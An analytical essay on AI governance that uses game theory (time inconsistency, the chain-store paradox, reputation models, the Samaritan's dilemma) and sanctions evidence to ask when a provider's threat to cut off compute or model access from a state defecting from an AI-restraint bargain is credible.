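# Credibility of threats to revoke benefits when revocation is costly to the provider

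## What the bargain is and what revoking costs the provider

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence rest on an exchange. A state (the recipient) promises not to develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In return, a government, a firm or a group of them (the provider) gives that state something it wants, such as computing power, access to models built by others, or money. Keeping the promise is restraint and breaking it is defection. If the recipient defects, the provider can withdraw all or part of the benefit, which is called revocation or a cutoff. Conditionality means making a benefit depend on the recipient's conduct.

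The idea has a precedent in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970. In it, most of the world's states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the treaty affirmed that they should share in the peaceful uses of nuclear technology. For AI, the bargain is still a proposal, and its weakness is that cutting off the benefit also hurts the provider. The benefit deters defection only if the recipient expects to lose it, and a threat to revoke it is credible if the provider would still want to carry it out after the recipient defected. A recipient that thinks the provider would rather keep selling can expect to break its promise and keep the benefit.

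We assume throughout, unless stated otherwise, that the provider learns of any defection. Detecting a secret AI project is a separate hard problem, but even perfect detection achieves nothing if nobody is willing to act on the findings.

### What the provider can give and take back

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible benefits into resources for developing AI, access to finished AI systems, and a share of the profits. The three differ in who would supply them and in how much a provider could take back.

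Resources include computing power ("compute"), data, skilled people and knowledge of how to train models. States could pool compute and grant access to it, much as a group of states pooled money for particle physics at CERN. Governments, philanthropists and cloud companies could also subsidise it. A provider can close a cloud account at any time. Chips shipped to the recipient's territory stay there and keep working unless the provider can switch them off remotely. The provider cannot take back published methods or the skills engineers learned in training courses.

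Access to AI systems would come mainly from the companies that build them, at full or reduced price, with governments perhaps paying part of it. The US Export-Import Bank already does this on a small scale, having authorised nearly $8 million of financing for foreign purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023. How easily a provider can revoke access depends on how it supplies the model. Many customers use an API, which passes their requests to a model running on the provider's computers, and the provider can shut that off at once. A recipient that has downloaded the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, no longer needs the provider. Dennis and colleagues note that once capabilities have spread widely in this way, recalling them becomes practically impossible.

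Profits could reach the recipient through companies that pledge part of very large future earnings, governments that tax AI firms and enlarge their aid budgets, or an international fund that holds AI shares and pays out the dividends. Recipients may prefer money because they can spend it on anything. The provider can stop future payments but is unlikely to recover money it has already paid.

Only benefits that the provider has yet to deliver can deter defection. If it hands over ten years' worth of chips and cash at the start, it has nothing left to withdraw. Cloud compute, API access and yearly payments suit the bargain better because the provider can stop them. But a defector also needs compute, so the provider would have to limit it to running existing models or closely monitor how the recipient uses it.

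### Withdrawal in existing proposals

The most detailed terms come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues count as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that many. Members could still own AI chips and run them under supervision. Purchases of more chips would carry a presumption of approval for members and of denial for outsiders. Scher and colleagues describe this access to chips as a positive incentive to join.

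Their draft gives the coalition several ways to take the incentive away. The methods for checking how members use their chips may include a remote switch, which the governing Executive Council could use to disable the chips if it cannot verify compliance. If the council finds a violation, it can require the offender to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend stronger measures, including sabotage and military action. A state that withdraws must give twelve months' notice and, during that year, surrender its large chip clusters or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues concede that exit terms are hard to enforce. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite the sanctions that followed.

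All of this gives the council the power to revoke benefits, but not necessarily a reason to use it. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and would take its active decisions by consensus, so either could block a penalty against itself, a friendly state or a valued customer. Whether they would allow a penalty depends on what they would lose by it, which the treaty text does not change.

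Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the treaty proposals made since 2023 and found three kinds of inducement to sign: a joint international laboratory, a share in AI resources for states not at the forefront, and limits on trade in AI products with states that stay outside. They also cite research finding that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms. They recommend a "conditional" treaty that would require states to pause the development of a model if public evaluators judge its risks unacceptable. Their list of provisions has no clause on granting or withdrawing benefits.

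When this literature discusses credibility, the concern is often that the provider will revoke benefits too readily, not that it will fail to revoke them. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading AI states could renege on their promises, or could let a recipient grow dependent on their models and then threaten to revoke access unless it adopts some unrelated policy. A recipient that had planned around the benefit could end up more vulnerable than if it had never received it. The danger is greater in a bargain over restraint, because a recipient that complies has no frontier model of its own to fall back on.

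States have standard remedies for this kind of mistrust, such as building a record of kept promises, ratifying treaties, and taking small reversible steps before large ones. These may all fail if one state gets so far ahead in AI that it could break any commitment without consequences.

### What revocation costs

The revocation cost is what the provider loses by cutting off a defecting state instead of continuing to serve it. The provider can lose revenue, since the recipient stops paying. It can damage an alliance, if the recipient or the recipient's friends matter to the provider for other reasons. It can also lose its reputation as a dependable supplier, because customers who have done nothing wrong now wonder whether they will be cut off too.

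All three were visible in June 2026, although no recipient had defected. The US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to end all foreign access to two of them, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not exempt Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan or Italy, and it immediately fractured relations with them, according to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026). Anthropic took both models offline to ensure compliance, so it presumably lost domestic sales as well. The government lifted the controls on 30 June but kept the power to revoke access again, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

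The damage to reputation seems to have outlived the cutoff. In October, more than three months after access returned, Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, still counted the brief shutoff among the reasons Europe wants its own AI systems. This is a commentator's judgement, not a measurement of lost sales. A cutoff under an agreement may do less damage to the provider's reputation, though it would lose the same fees, because buyers who see a supplier punish a broken promise under rules published in advance have less to fear than buyers who see it cut off everyone without warning.

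The party that decides on a cutoff also need not be the one that bears the loss. In June 2026, a company lost customers because of a cutoff that a government ordered.

The revocation cost does not include money the provider has already spent on the benefit. Suppose it spent 20 on a data centre to serve the recipient. The 20 is gone whether the provider revokes or keeps serving, so it gives no reason to prefer either. A minister may still find it painful to abandon an expensive project, and that may sway the decision. The 20 would matter only if the provider could recover some of it by revoking, for instance by renting the machines to somebody else, which would make revoking cheaper.

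### A numerical example

A small example with invented numbers shows the provider's difficulty. Each year the recipient chooses restraint or defection, and the provider sees that choice before deciding whether to continue the service or revoke it. The service is worth 10 a year to the recipient. Defecting is worth another 5, whether or not the provider revokes the service. The provider earns 4 a year in fees after running costs, and values the recipient's restraint at 6.

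Those four numbers determine what each side gets in every outcome. If the recipient shows restraint and the provider continues the service, the recipient gets 10 and the provider also gets 10, of which 4 is fees and 6 is the value of the restraint. If the recipient defects and the provider continues the service, the recipient gets 15, which is 10 from the service plus 5 from defecting, and the provider gets only the 4 in fees. If the recipient defects and the provider revokes the service, the recipient gets only the 5 and the provider gets nothing. If the provider revokes the service even though the recipient has shown restraint, the recipient gets nothing and the provider still gets the 6.

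| Yearly payoffs (recipient, provider) | Provider continues service | Provider revokes |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient shows restraint | 10, 10 | 0, 6 |
| Recipient defects | 15, 4 | 5, 0 |

If the recipient is sure that defecting would end the service, it expects 5 from defecting and 10 from keeping its promise, so it keeps its promise. If it is sure that the service would continue, it expects 15 from defecting, so it defects. If it puts probability *p* on revocation, defecting brings 5*p* + 15(1 − *p*), or 15 − 10*p*, on average. This is less than 10 only when *p* is above one half, so the recipient is deterred only if it thinks revocation is more likely than not.

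Now suppose the recipient has defected. The provider has lost the 6 that restraint was worth to it this year, and revoking will not bring that back. It gets 4 if it continues to serve and 0 if it revokes, so it does better by continuing. The recipient can work this out beforehand, and so it defects. The recipient ends up with 15 and the provider with 4, although the provider would much have preferred 10 each and would have got it if the recipient had believed the threat. This is a case of time inconsistency, in which the plan that is best to announce in advance is no longer best when the time comes to act on it.

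The revocation cost here is 4, all of it from lost fees. If revoking also offended an ally or made a customer elsewhere nervous, the provider's payoff from revoking would fall below zero, widening the gap between that payoff and the payoff from continuing the benefit.

The example favors the bargain by making the service worth more to the recipient than defection. If defecting brought 12 instead of 5, the recipient would defect even if revocation were certain, since 12 without the service beats 10 with it. Real gains from defection could be that large. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that the gains from violating an agreement may look large enough for states to spend billions of dollars on evading detection. The terms of the agreement can also affect the temptation to defect. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled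 Guarantees* (2025) presents a simple model of two blocs that can cooperate or race. In this model, the most stable agreement is the one that adds least to the first defector's chance of winning the race.

### The threat and the promise

The bargain works only if the recipient believes both the provider's threat to revoke the service after a defection and its promise to keep serving a recipient that complies. A recipient that expects to lose the service whatever it does gets 0 from restraint and 5 from defection, so it will defect.

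In the example, the provider's promise to continue benefits for a compliant recipient needs no separate enforcement, because continuing is worth 10 to the provider and revoking is worth 6. The difference is the 4 in fees that the provider would lose by revoking. That same loss makes its threat to revoke benefits from a non-compliant recipient not credible.

The position reverses if the fee becomes a grant, so that the provider pays 4 a year to supply the service instead of earning 4, and the other numbers stay the same. After a defection, the provider would lose 4 by continuing and nothing by revoking, so it would prefer to revoke. But with a compliant recipient it gets 2 by continuing and 6 by revoking, so within a single year it is tempted to stop paying a state that has kept its word. Recipients have reason to be suspicious about grants. Dennis and colleagues point out that in 2023 only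 five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target for foreign aid, 0.7 per cent of national income. The threat to revoke therefore tends to be hard to believe when the benefit is commercial access, while the promise to continue tends to be hard to believe when the benefit is aid. Cutting off aid is also difficult when it would hurt people the provider wants to help.

### Two terms from game theory

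A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. The threat in the example seems to work by that test. If the provider's strategy is to serve after restraint and revoke after defection, a recipient who shows restraint would fall from 10 to 5 by defecting. The provider gains nothing by changing its strategy, since it never has to carry out the threat.

This test is flawed because it lets a player rely on a threat that is never challenged. Subgame-perfect equilibrium is a stricter test, which requires that no player can gain by deviating alone after any history of play, including histories that the strategies would never produce. The threat fails this test because, if the recipient did defect, the provider would choose a payoff of 4 over 0. If the game lasts a single year, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium has the provider serving in every case and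 the recipient defecting.

A bargain over AI would last for many years, so it matters how much each side cares about later years. The discount factor is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives next year's payoff relative to this year's. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 4 next year counts as 3.6 today, and the same payoff a year later counts as 3.24. Fees of 4 a year forever, starting now, are worth 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 today. With a factor of 0.5, they are worth only 8. A government that expects to lose the next election, or a firm that is short of cash, may behave as if its factor were low. A more patient provider gives more weight both to the fees it would lose from a permanent cutoff and to any future restraint the cutoff might secure.

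## Time inconsistency, and when reputation overcomes it

Economists came across the provider's problem in the 1970s while studying government policy. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) call a policy consistent if it is the best choice in every period, given what has already happened and that policymakers will choose the same way in the future. They showed that a consistent policy usually gives a worse result than choosing the best plan at the start and keeping to it.

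One of their examples is a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there, and nobody would if people were sure the government would never pay for dams and levees. But once the houses are built, protecting them is worth the money. People expect this, so they build, and the government pays. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, it is efficient to let everybody use it, but inventors who expected that would have less reason to invent.

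In both examples, people act first, based on a forecast of what the government will do later. When the time comes, the government treats their decisions as fixed and chooses the best policy from there, ignoring how the forecast of its policy affected those decisions. Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness is not the cause, since their policymaker takes the whole future into account. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, where citizens' interests don't conflict.

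The provider in the numerical example is in the same position as the government. If it could fix the probability of revocation before the recipient chose, any probability above one half would keep the recipient from defecting, and the provider would get 10 without ever having to revoke. But the provider chooses only after a defection, so the recipient expects it to serve.

### How strongly the recipient must believe the threat

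The threshold of one half in the example is the gain from defecting, 5, divided by the value of the service, 10. In general, deterrence requires the probability *q* that the provider revokes after a defection to be at least *g*/*s*, where *g* is the gain from defecting and *s* is the value of the service. If the service were worth 20, a probability of one quarter would be enough. If the service were still worth 10 but defecting brought 8, the recipient would have to think revocation at least 80 per cent likely.

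A provider that misses some defections has to revoke more often in the cases it discovers. Deterrence here requires that at least half of all defections lead to revocation, so a provider that discovered only 60 per cent of them would have to revoke in at least 83 per cent of those cases (0.6 × 0.83 ≈ 0.5). If it discovered fewer than half, it would not deter defection even by revoking every time.

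### The chain-store paradox

A provider that deals with many states may have a reason to revoke benefits after all. If it keeps serving a state that defects, the others will notice, so it may accept the loss from cutting that state off to deter the rest from defecting.

*The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) tests this reasoning on a chain of shops. In each town where the chain has a branch, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If one opens, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. A price war costs the chain more than it earns in that town, but it might deter rivals elsewhere.

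Suppose a provider in the chain's place deals with twenty states, one after another, and each state has seen everything that happened before its turn. If the twentieth state defects, there is no later state to deter, so the provider continues service and keeps the fees. The twentieth state knows this and defects. Revoking the nineteenth state's benefits would therefore not deter the twentieth, so the provider would keep serving the nineteenth too. Expecting this, the nineteenth also defects. The same argument applies to the eighteenth and so on, back to the first.

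Even if the provider had cut off nineteen defectors in a row, the twentieth state would still expect to keep its service, because it would still know that revoking did not pay. Selten accepted the logic but did not believe that people would behave this way, and he called the result a "disturbing disagreement" between game theory and plausible behaviour. He thought that explaining the disagreement would require a theory of limited rationality.

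### How a small doubt restores the threat

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) and *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982), published together, explain the paradox while keeping the players rational. Both papers trace it to the assumption that every rival knows exactly what a price war costs the chain, knows that the other rivals know it, and so on, but real governments are never that sure about one another.

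Suppose states think the provider might be strict, meaning that after a defection it would rather revoke than serve. A strict provider might be a government that wants to avoid helping a state with a frontier AI project more than it wants the fees. An ordinary provider has the payoffs in the example. Only the provider knows which type it is. Its reputation, *r*, is the probability that states assign to its being strict.

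Two states are enough to show how this works. When the last state decides, an ordinary provider no longer has a reason to protect its reputation, so it will serve a defector. Only a strict provider would revoke, so the last state shows restraint only if *r* is at least one half.

Now suppose that *r* is lower than that and the earlier state defects. In equilibrium, an ordinary provider revokes some of the time, just often enough that a revocation raises the provider's reputation from *r* to one half. If it always served, a revocation would prove the provider strict and the last state would show restraint, so an ordinary provider would gain by revoking, giving up 4 now for an extra 6 later. If it always revoked, a revocation would reveal nothing about the provider's type, the last state would still defect, and the 4 would be wasted. For a revocation to raise the reputation to one half, strict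 providers must account for half of all revocations. Since a strict provider always revokes, the total probability of revocation is 2*r*. The earlier state shows restraint if 2*r* is at least one half, so a reputation of one quarter is now enough.

Each additional state halves the required reputation again. With *k* states still to decide, including the current one, the provider deters the current state if *r* is above (1/2)<sup>*k*</sup>. For other gains from defecting, the threshold is (*g*/*s*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The table gives the reputation needed in the example and in a version where defecting brings 8.

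| States still to decide | Reputation needed if defecting brings 5 | Reputation needed if defecting brings 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 25% | 64% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 51% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 33% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 21% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% |

In the example, a chance of less than 1 per cent that the provider is strict is enough when seven states remain. If defecting brings 8, the provider needs 21 states for the same effect, so the result is much less impressive when the temptation to defect is strong.

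Suppose a provider with a reputation of 1 per cent deals with fifty states in turn. The first 44 show restraint, so the provider does not have to revoke anything. The 45th has only five states after it and puts the chance of revocation at 32 per cent, so it defects. If the provider still serves it, everyone learns that the provider is ordinary, and the last five states defect as well. If the provider revokes, its reputation rises to about 3 per cent, which leaves the next state indifferent between restraint and defection. An ordinary provider can expect a total payoff of 464 from the whole series, compared with 200 if every state had known the provider's payoffs from the start.

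Milgrom and Roberts find the same pattern under slightly different assumptions. Their chain always loses money on a price war, but rivals suspect that it may fight every time, or never fight, out of habit. The cost of fighting also varies from chain to chain. A chain willing to fight when a few markets remain is also willing when more remain, and a reputation is worth more to a patient chain. Some rivals enter even when a price war is certain, like a state that values defection more than the service.

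Kreps and Wilson report Milgrom's point that reputation can work even if every rival knows the chain is ordinary, as long as each is unsure whether the others know.

### How well the model fits an AI agreement

The example fits the conditions of Kreps and Wilson's main result, which describes the game with two ratios. The gain from defecting divided by the value of the service must lie between 0 and 1, and here it is 5/10. Their simplest solution also requires the value of restraint divided by the revocation cost to be above 1, and here it is 6/4, or 1.5. If revoking costs the provider more than 6, the second ratio falls below 1. Kreps and Wilson found that early defections are still deterred in that case, but play near the end becomes more complicated.

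The provider must also be patient enough. Revoking costs it 4 now and gains it at most 6 from each later state. With a discount factor of *d* from one decision to the next, an endless series of such gains is worth 6*d*/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 4 only when *d* is above 0.4. Below that, an ordinary provider gives in to the first defector. Decisions may be more than a year apart, so even a provider that discounts little from year to year can fall below 0.4. With a yearly factor of 0.9 and one such decision every nine years, *d* is about 0.39.

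The model's assumption that all states are the same size matters more. Suppose the defector is a very large customer, so cutting it off costs 60, while restraint from each other state is worth 6. With a discount factor of 0.9, restraint from one more state in every future year is worth 54, so the provider would rather keep the large customer even if revoking were certain to secure that restraint. Reputation can therefore make a threat believable against small customers but not against the largest one.

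The other states must also see both the defection and the response. If a provider learns of a defection through its own intelligence service, it can say nothing and keep collecting fees without damaging its reputation. A defector that expects this has little reason to fear revocation. Publishing inspection findings would remove the option of staying silent, but would also reveal more about how the provider detects cheating.

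A change of government can also alter a provider's reputation. Kydland and Prescott note that a new administration changes expectations immediately because people know its aims are different. If strictness is associated with a particular president or cabinet, the next one starts with whatever reputation other states will give it. It is even harder to judge how strict a provider made up of several governments will be, since a cutoff may depend on the most reluctant one.

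A known last state is less of a worry, because few agreements have one. If the series of decisions has no definite end, Selten's argument has nowhere to start. Milgrom and Roberts show that the threat can then be credible without any doubt about the provider's payoffs, but also that there are many other equilibria, so the theory no longer predicts that it will be. (Punishments that both sides would later prefer to drop bring a further difficulty, which belongs to renegotiation.)

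#### When the recipient has a reputation too

So far, only the provider has had private information. Kreps and Wilson find the same equilibrium when a single recipient decides repeatedly, rather than many states in turn, as long as everybody knows what the recipient wants. The equilibrium changes if the provider is unsure what the recipient wants. The recipient may be a state that gains from defecting even without the service, as it would if defecting brought 12. An ordinary recipient can then defect and accept cutoffs to pass for such a state, while an ordinary provider keeps revoking to pass for strict, and both lose until one gives in.

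Who is likely to give in depends on the two reputations. With the example's numbers, and decisions coming in quick succession, the provider has the initial advantage if the chance that the recipient cannot be deterred is below *r*<sup>2/3</sup>. For a provider with a reputation of 1 per cent, that threshold is about 4.6 per cent. For a state that has already lived through years of sanctions, the chance might well be higher. When each decision falls to a different state, those states have little reason to bluff in this way, because they have no later decisions in which to benefit from it.

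#### Where strictness comes from

Kreps and Wilson assume that some providers are strict. A government might instead try to become strict, for example by giving an agency private orders to revoke. In *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996) studied a chain that may be able to bind itself to a plan at the start. In their model, even a tiny chance that rivals misread the plan brings Selten's paradox back in full.

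To see why, suppose the bound provider's plan includes some revocations, and consider the last one. An ordinary provider copies the bound one until that point, so states cannot tell from the record which of the two they are facing. The state whose defection would trigger the last planned revocation still thinks the provider is probably ordinary, so it defects. Later states will defect whatever happens, so the revocation would only cost the provider money, and a provider choosing its plan would leave it out. The same reasoning then eliminates the revocation before it. Adolph and Wolfstetter rule out plans that use chance, and they concede that allowing them might restore some of the value of commitment. Still, their result gives a provider reason to doubt that it can gain a reputation from instructions nobody else can read reliably.

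Kreps and Wilson acknowledged two weaknesses in their model. First, a single failure to fight permanently ruins the chain's reputation. They admitted that this biases the model in favor of reputation, which seems to be powerful because it is fragile. If states were willing to forgive one lapse, the provider would have less to lose by lapsing. Second, they suspected that a theorist could obtain almost any result by choosing which small doubt to put in the rivals' minds. Evidence is needed to determine whether states treat a cutoff as a sign of how the provider will act next time.

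### Evidence from past threats

The most direct test is Peterson's *Sending a Message* (2013), a statistical study of American threats to impose sanctions between 1971 and 2000. When a country resists such a threat, the United States can impose the sanctions or back down. Peterson examined whether that choice affects how the next threatened country responds. He found strong evidence that a country is less likely to give in if the United States has recently backed down against another country. He found somewhat weaker evidence that a country is more likely to give in if the United States has recently imposed sanctions on another.

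This lopsided result is roughly what Kreps and Wilson's model predicts. If an ordinary provider serves a defector, the other states immediately learn that it is ordinary, but they learn nothing new from a revocation that everyone expected. The result suggests that one unpunished defection could damage an AI provider's credibility more than one cutoff would strengthen it.

The study cannot settle whether backing down weakens later threats, because the United States did not decide at random when to back down. A weak economy might make it abandon one threat and also make its next one less frightening, even if no country had learned anything from the first. The United States also deals with nearly every country and will go on doing so, whereas an AI provider with a handful of recipients has fewer chances to build a record and fewer observers who would use it.

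Scholars of military threats tend to be more doubtful that reputation matters. Todd Sechser, a political scientist at the University of Virginia who studies threats quantitatively, found few reputational benefits from following through and "considerable reputation costs". If that held for AI, a provider that cut off a defector to impress other states would lose fees and also damage its reputation.

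Part of the disagreement is about measurement. Two other political scientists, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, argue that a state's reputation affects how often it gets into later disputes. They define a state's reputation for resolve as what other states think of its willingness to risk war. A critique in War on the Rocks objects that their data instead record whether the state won or lost earlier disputes. A state that loses may look weak-willed, but it may also be weaker than before, and either could lead another state to challenge it. The same ambiguity would arise if a provider failed to revoke a benefit. Other states might conclude that it lacked the will or that it needed the money, and only the first conclusion would still apply once its finances improved.

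A believed threat is not always enough, either, because the threatened country must also believe that giving in will spare it. Cebul and his co-authors cite a review by Art and Cronin of 15 prominent cases in which the United States tried to coerce another state. The review found no complete successes and more failures than partial successes, although the United States had plenty of power and had often shown that it would use it. These were hard cases, since the demands touched a government's survival or its nuclear weapons. A promise not to build frontier AI may or may not feel as weighty.

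### Resolve and reliability

That second belief is about how an AI provider treats states that keep their promise. The calculation so far leaves out the risk that such states lose the service anyway. Let *e* be the probability that the provider cuts off a state that has shown restraint, whether by mistake, for leverage or out of carelessness. Restraint then brings the recipient 10(1 − *e*), while defection still brings 15 − 10*q*. Restraint is at least as good only if *q* − *e* is at least one half.

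Deterrence therefore depends on the difference between how the provider treats defectors and how it treats everyone else. A provider that revokes after 80 per cent of defections has a believable threat by the earlier standard. But if it also cuts off 40 per cent of the states that comply, the difference is only 0.4 and every state should defect. An unexplained cutoff can thus weaken deterrence while making the provider look tough, because it raises *e* as well as *q*. The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models, which affected states that had broken no promise, was a cutoff of this kind.

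If a provider cuts off a state that it accuses of running a secret project, would-be defectors and loyal customers may draw different lessons. Governments tempted to start such a project see that the provider is prepared to lose money, but governments that have kept their word cannot check the accusation and have to consider that they might be next. The more the provider's evidence depends on secret intelligence, the harder it is to gain a reputation for carrying out threats without losing one for treating compliant customers fairly.

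In Kreps and Wilson's terms, states may suspect the provider of being capricious, meaning that it revokes whatever the recipient does. If they see only the cutoff, and not what the recipient did, they will more strongly suspect both that the provider is strict and that it is capricious. A record of punishing defectors will not separate the two types, because both punish defectors. Years of uninterrupted service to states that comply will, so a useful record consists mostly of renewals. This service costs the provider nothing extra in the example, where it earns 4 in fees by continuing.

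It also helps if the provider says beforehand what would end the benefit. *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, a study of American aid and sanctions, distinguishes aid sanctions from ordinary aid reductions in this way. A recipient threatened with a sanction can keep the money by meeting the donor's explicit demand, but it has no such option when the donor merely cuts its budget, even for political reasons. Similarly, if the conditions are stated beforehand, a loyal AI customer that sees another customer cut off can tell what it would have to do to be cut off itself.

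Some conflict would remain even under clear rules. Customers want a provider that overlooks small or doubtful breaches, but a reputation for doing so invites small breaches. A provider that acts only on strong evidence will wrongly cut off fewer customers, which lowers *e*, but it will also let more defectors go, which lowers *q*. Stricter proof helps deterrence only if it reduces wrongful cutoffs by more than it reduces deserved ones.

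### When the recipient can go back to racing

A recipient might still trust a provider with no record if it could hurt the provider for breaking its word. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models this situation. A leading state and a lagging state compete to reach "transformative AI", a breakthrough that benefits the winner and harms the loser. Neither knows how many discoveries the breakthrough will take. In each period, either state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that hurts both. The leader can share some of its knowledge with the laggard.

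In the bargain they study, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so its lead stays the same. The laggard gets a growing stock of useful technology without paying for research, and the leader is guaranteed to reach the breakthrough first. If either breaks the deal, each permanently returns to doing whatever is best for itself without one, which usually means racing.

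Stafford and Trager compare this with a deal in which the leader pays the laggard to stay out. Under that deal, the leader's advantage grows with every discovery. At some point the laggard may be so far behind that it would not race even if the money stopped, and then the leader has no reason to keep paying. Foreseeing this, the laggard would do better to start racing shortly before that point. The leader, expecting that, would stop paying earlier still, and the deal unravels back to the beginning, much as Selten's chain of threats does. Sharing technology avoids this because the gap never widens. The laggard can always resume racing, and the leader keeps sharing to prevent that.

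In some of the calculated cases both deals work, and in others only payment does. Sharing has the advantage when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably far off, because the laggard can then foresee with some confidence when payments would end, while a sharing deal is likely to last long enough to be worth keeping.

The size of the lead also matters. With one set of invented values, the sharing deal holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If it is one ahead, the laggard thinks its chances are good enough to race, and if it is three or more ahead, the leader does not fear the laggard enough to keep sharing. When Stafford and Trager reduced what the laggard loses by coming second from 4 to 1 per period, the deal did not hold at any gap, because the leader had too little to fear from a race. In other versions of the model, a very large lead is no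 obstacle, either because the laggard gives up anyway or because the leader will share just to avoid the accidents that the laggard's research would cause.

The model deals mainly with the recipient's fear that the provider will stop delivering. The provider's own threat to stop is easy to believe in this model because the leader earns no fees from sharing. Once the laggard is racing, another gift would only help a rival and use up an advantage, so the leader gains by withholding it. A company selling computing time to a defector would lose revenue by cutting it off, and nothing in the model makes the company more willing to do that.

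Stafford and Trager mention that the leader could also compensate the laggard with API access, which lets it use the technology without learning how it works. API access is among the easiest benefits to switch off, which makes the provider's threat more credible. But it does little to keep the recipient close behind the leader technologically, so it does not protect the recipient if the provider later loses interest in the deal. Shared knowledge does provide that protection, but the provider can withhold only what it has not yet shared.

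Stafford and Trager find a similar exchange in the negotiations over the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union began with a draft about stopping the spread of weapons, then added guarantees of civilian nuclear technology after other governments objected, including several that American intelligence had judged able to build a bomb within a decade. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most of the major suppliers made their help conditional on joining nonproliferation agreements, which persuaded some states to sign.

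Civilian help also carried a risk, since some studies find that states receiving it were more likely to pursue weapons. Knowledge that preserves a recipient's ability to race also makes racing more attractive. In the numerical example, if the gain from defecting rose from 5 to 8 because of shared technology, the recipient could rely more on the provider's promise, but it would keep its own promise only if it thought revocation at least 80 per cent likely.

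## The Samaritan's dilemma: when the cutoff harms people the provider wants to help

The provider in the numerical example keeps serving a defector because it wants the fees. A real provider might also do so because clinics and schools in the defecting state use its AI, and it does not want to hurt the people who rely on them. Economists who study charity and foreign aid call this problem the Samaritan's dilemma, after the traveller in the Bible who stopped to help an injured stranger.

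### Buchanan's two Samaritans

The economist James Buchanan introduced the term in his 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*. In it, a Samaritan chooses whether to help a beneficiary, who chooses whether to work. Each ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Buchanan described an active Samaritan, who prefers to help whatever the beneficiary does, and a passive one, who prefers to help only if the beneficiary does not work.

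Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* reproduces Buchanan's rankings for the active case. The passive-case rankings below are one set that fits the description.

| Rankings (Samaritan, beneficiary) | Active Samaritan | Passive Samaritan |
|---|---|---|
| She helps, he works | 4, 3 | 3, 3 |
| She helps, he does not work | 3, 4 | 2, 4 |
| She refuses, he works | 2, 2 | 4, 2 |
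| She refuses, he does not work | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The active Samaritan prefers helping to refusing whether the beneficiary works (a payoff of 4 versus 2) or not (3 versus 1). The beneficiary knows she will help either way, so he does not work, which he prefers (4) to working (3). She ends up with her second-best outcome, supporting somebody who could have worked.

The passive Samaritan would most like the beneficiary to manage alone, but she would rather help than watch him starve. Her outcome depends on who moves first. If she refuses first and cannot change her mind, he works, because his payoff is 2 instead of 1, and she gets her best outcome. If he stops working first, she helps. Sescon likens this to Hawk-Dove, a game in which each side wants the other to back down.

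Moving first doesn't help the active Samaritan, because an unconditional refusal gets her only 2. She needs to threaten to refuse help unless he works. He would then get 3 by working and 1 by not working, so he would work. But if he still didn't work, she would have to choose refusing, which she ranks at 1, over helping, which she ranks at 3. The provider in the numerical example has the same problem, because it does better by continuing the service after both restraint (10 against 6) and defection (4 against 0).

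Buchanan thought the Samaritan needed "strategic courage", the willingness to bear the pain of refusing now so that the beneficiary changes his behaviour later. In a 2021 ProMarket article on the essay, Alain Marciano describes two ways to exercise this courage. The Samaritan can weigh today's pain against the future benefit, as a provider does when it revokes to protect its reputation. Or she can follow an ethic of personal responsibility and help only people who make an effort, however much it hurts to refuse the others. A provider that did this would be strict in Kreps and Wilson's sense, since it would rather revoke than serve a defector. Buchanan feared that people had become too "soft" for either approach, and Sescon reports that he partly blamed growing affluence.

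Some charities have tried to achieve the same result with rules. *Aid, ethics, and the Samaritan's dilemma* gives the example of an association that governed poor relief in Chicago from the 1850s to the 1880s.

Buchanan did not say why the Samaritan helps. In *Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*, Dughera and Marciano added altruism to his model and found that it does not explain the dilemma by itself. A Samaritan who enjoys seeing the beneficiary better off may have no complaint if the beneficiary takes the money and doesn't work. To get Buchanan's results, they also had to assume that the Samaritan dislikes helping someone who gives nothing back. They also found that more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to show strategic courage.

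In the numerical example, suppose the provider earns 4 by serving a defector but resents doing so. If the resentment counts as a loss of 3, the provider gets 1 by continuing and 0 by revoking, so it continues. If the resentment counts as a loss of 5, continuing yields −1, so it revokes. Resentment makes the threat to revoke credible only when it outweighs everything the provider would lose by revoking.

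### Why need attracts aid

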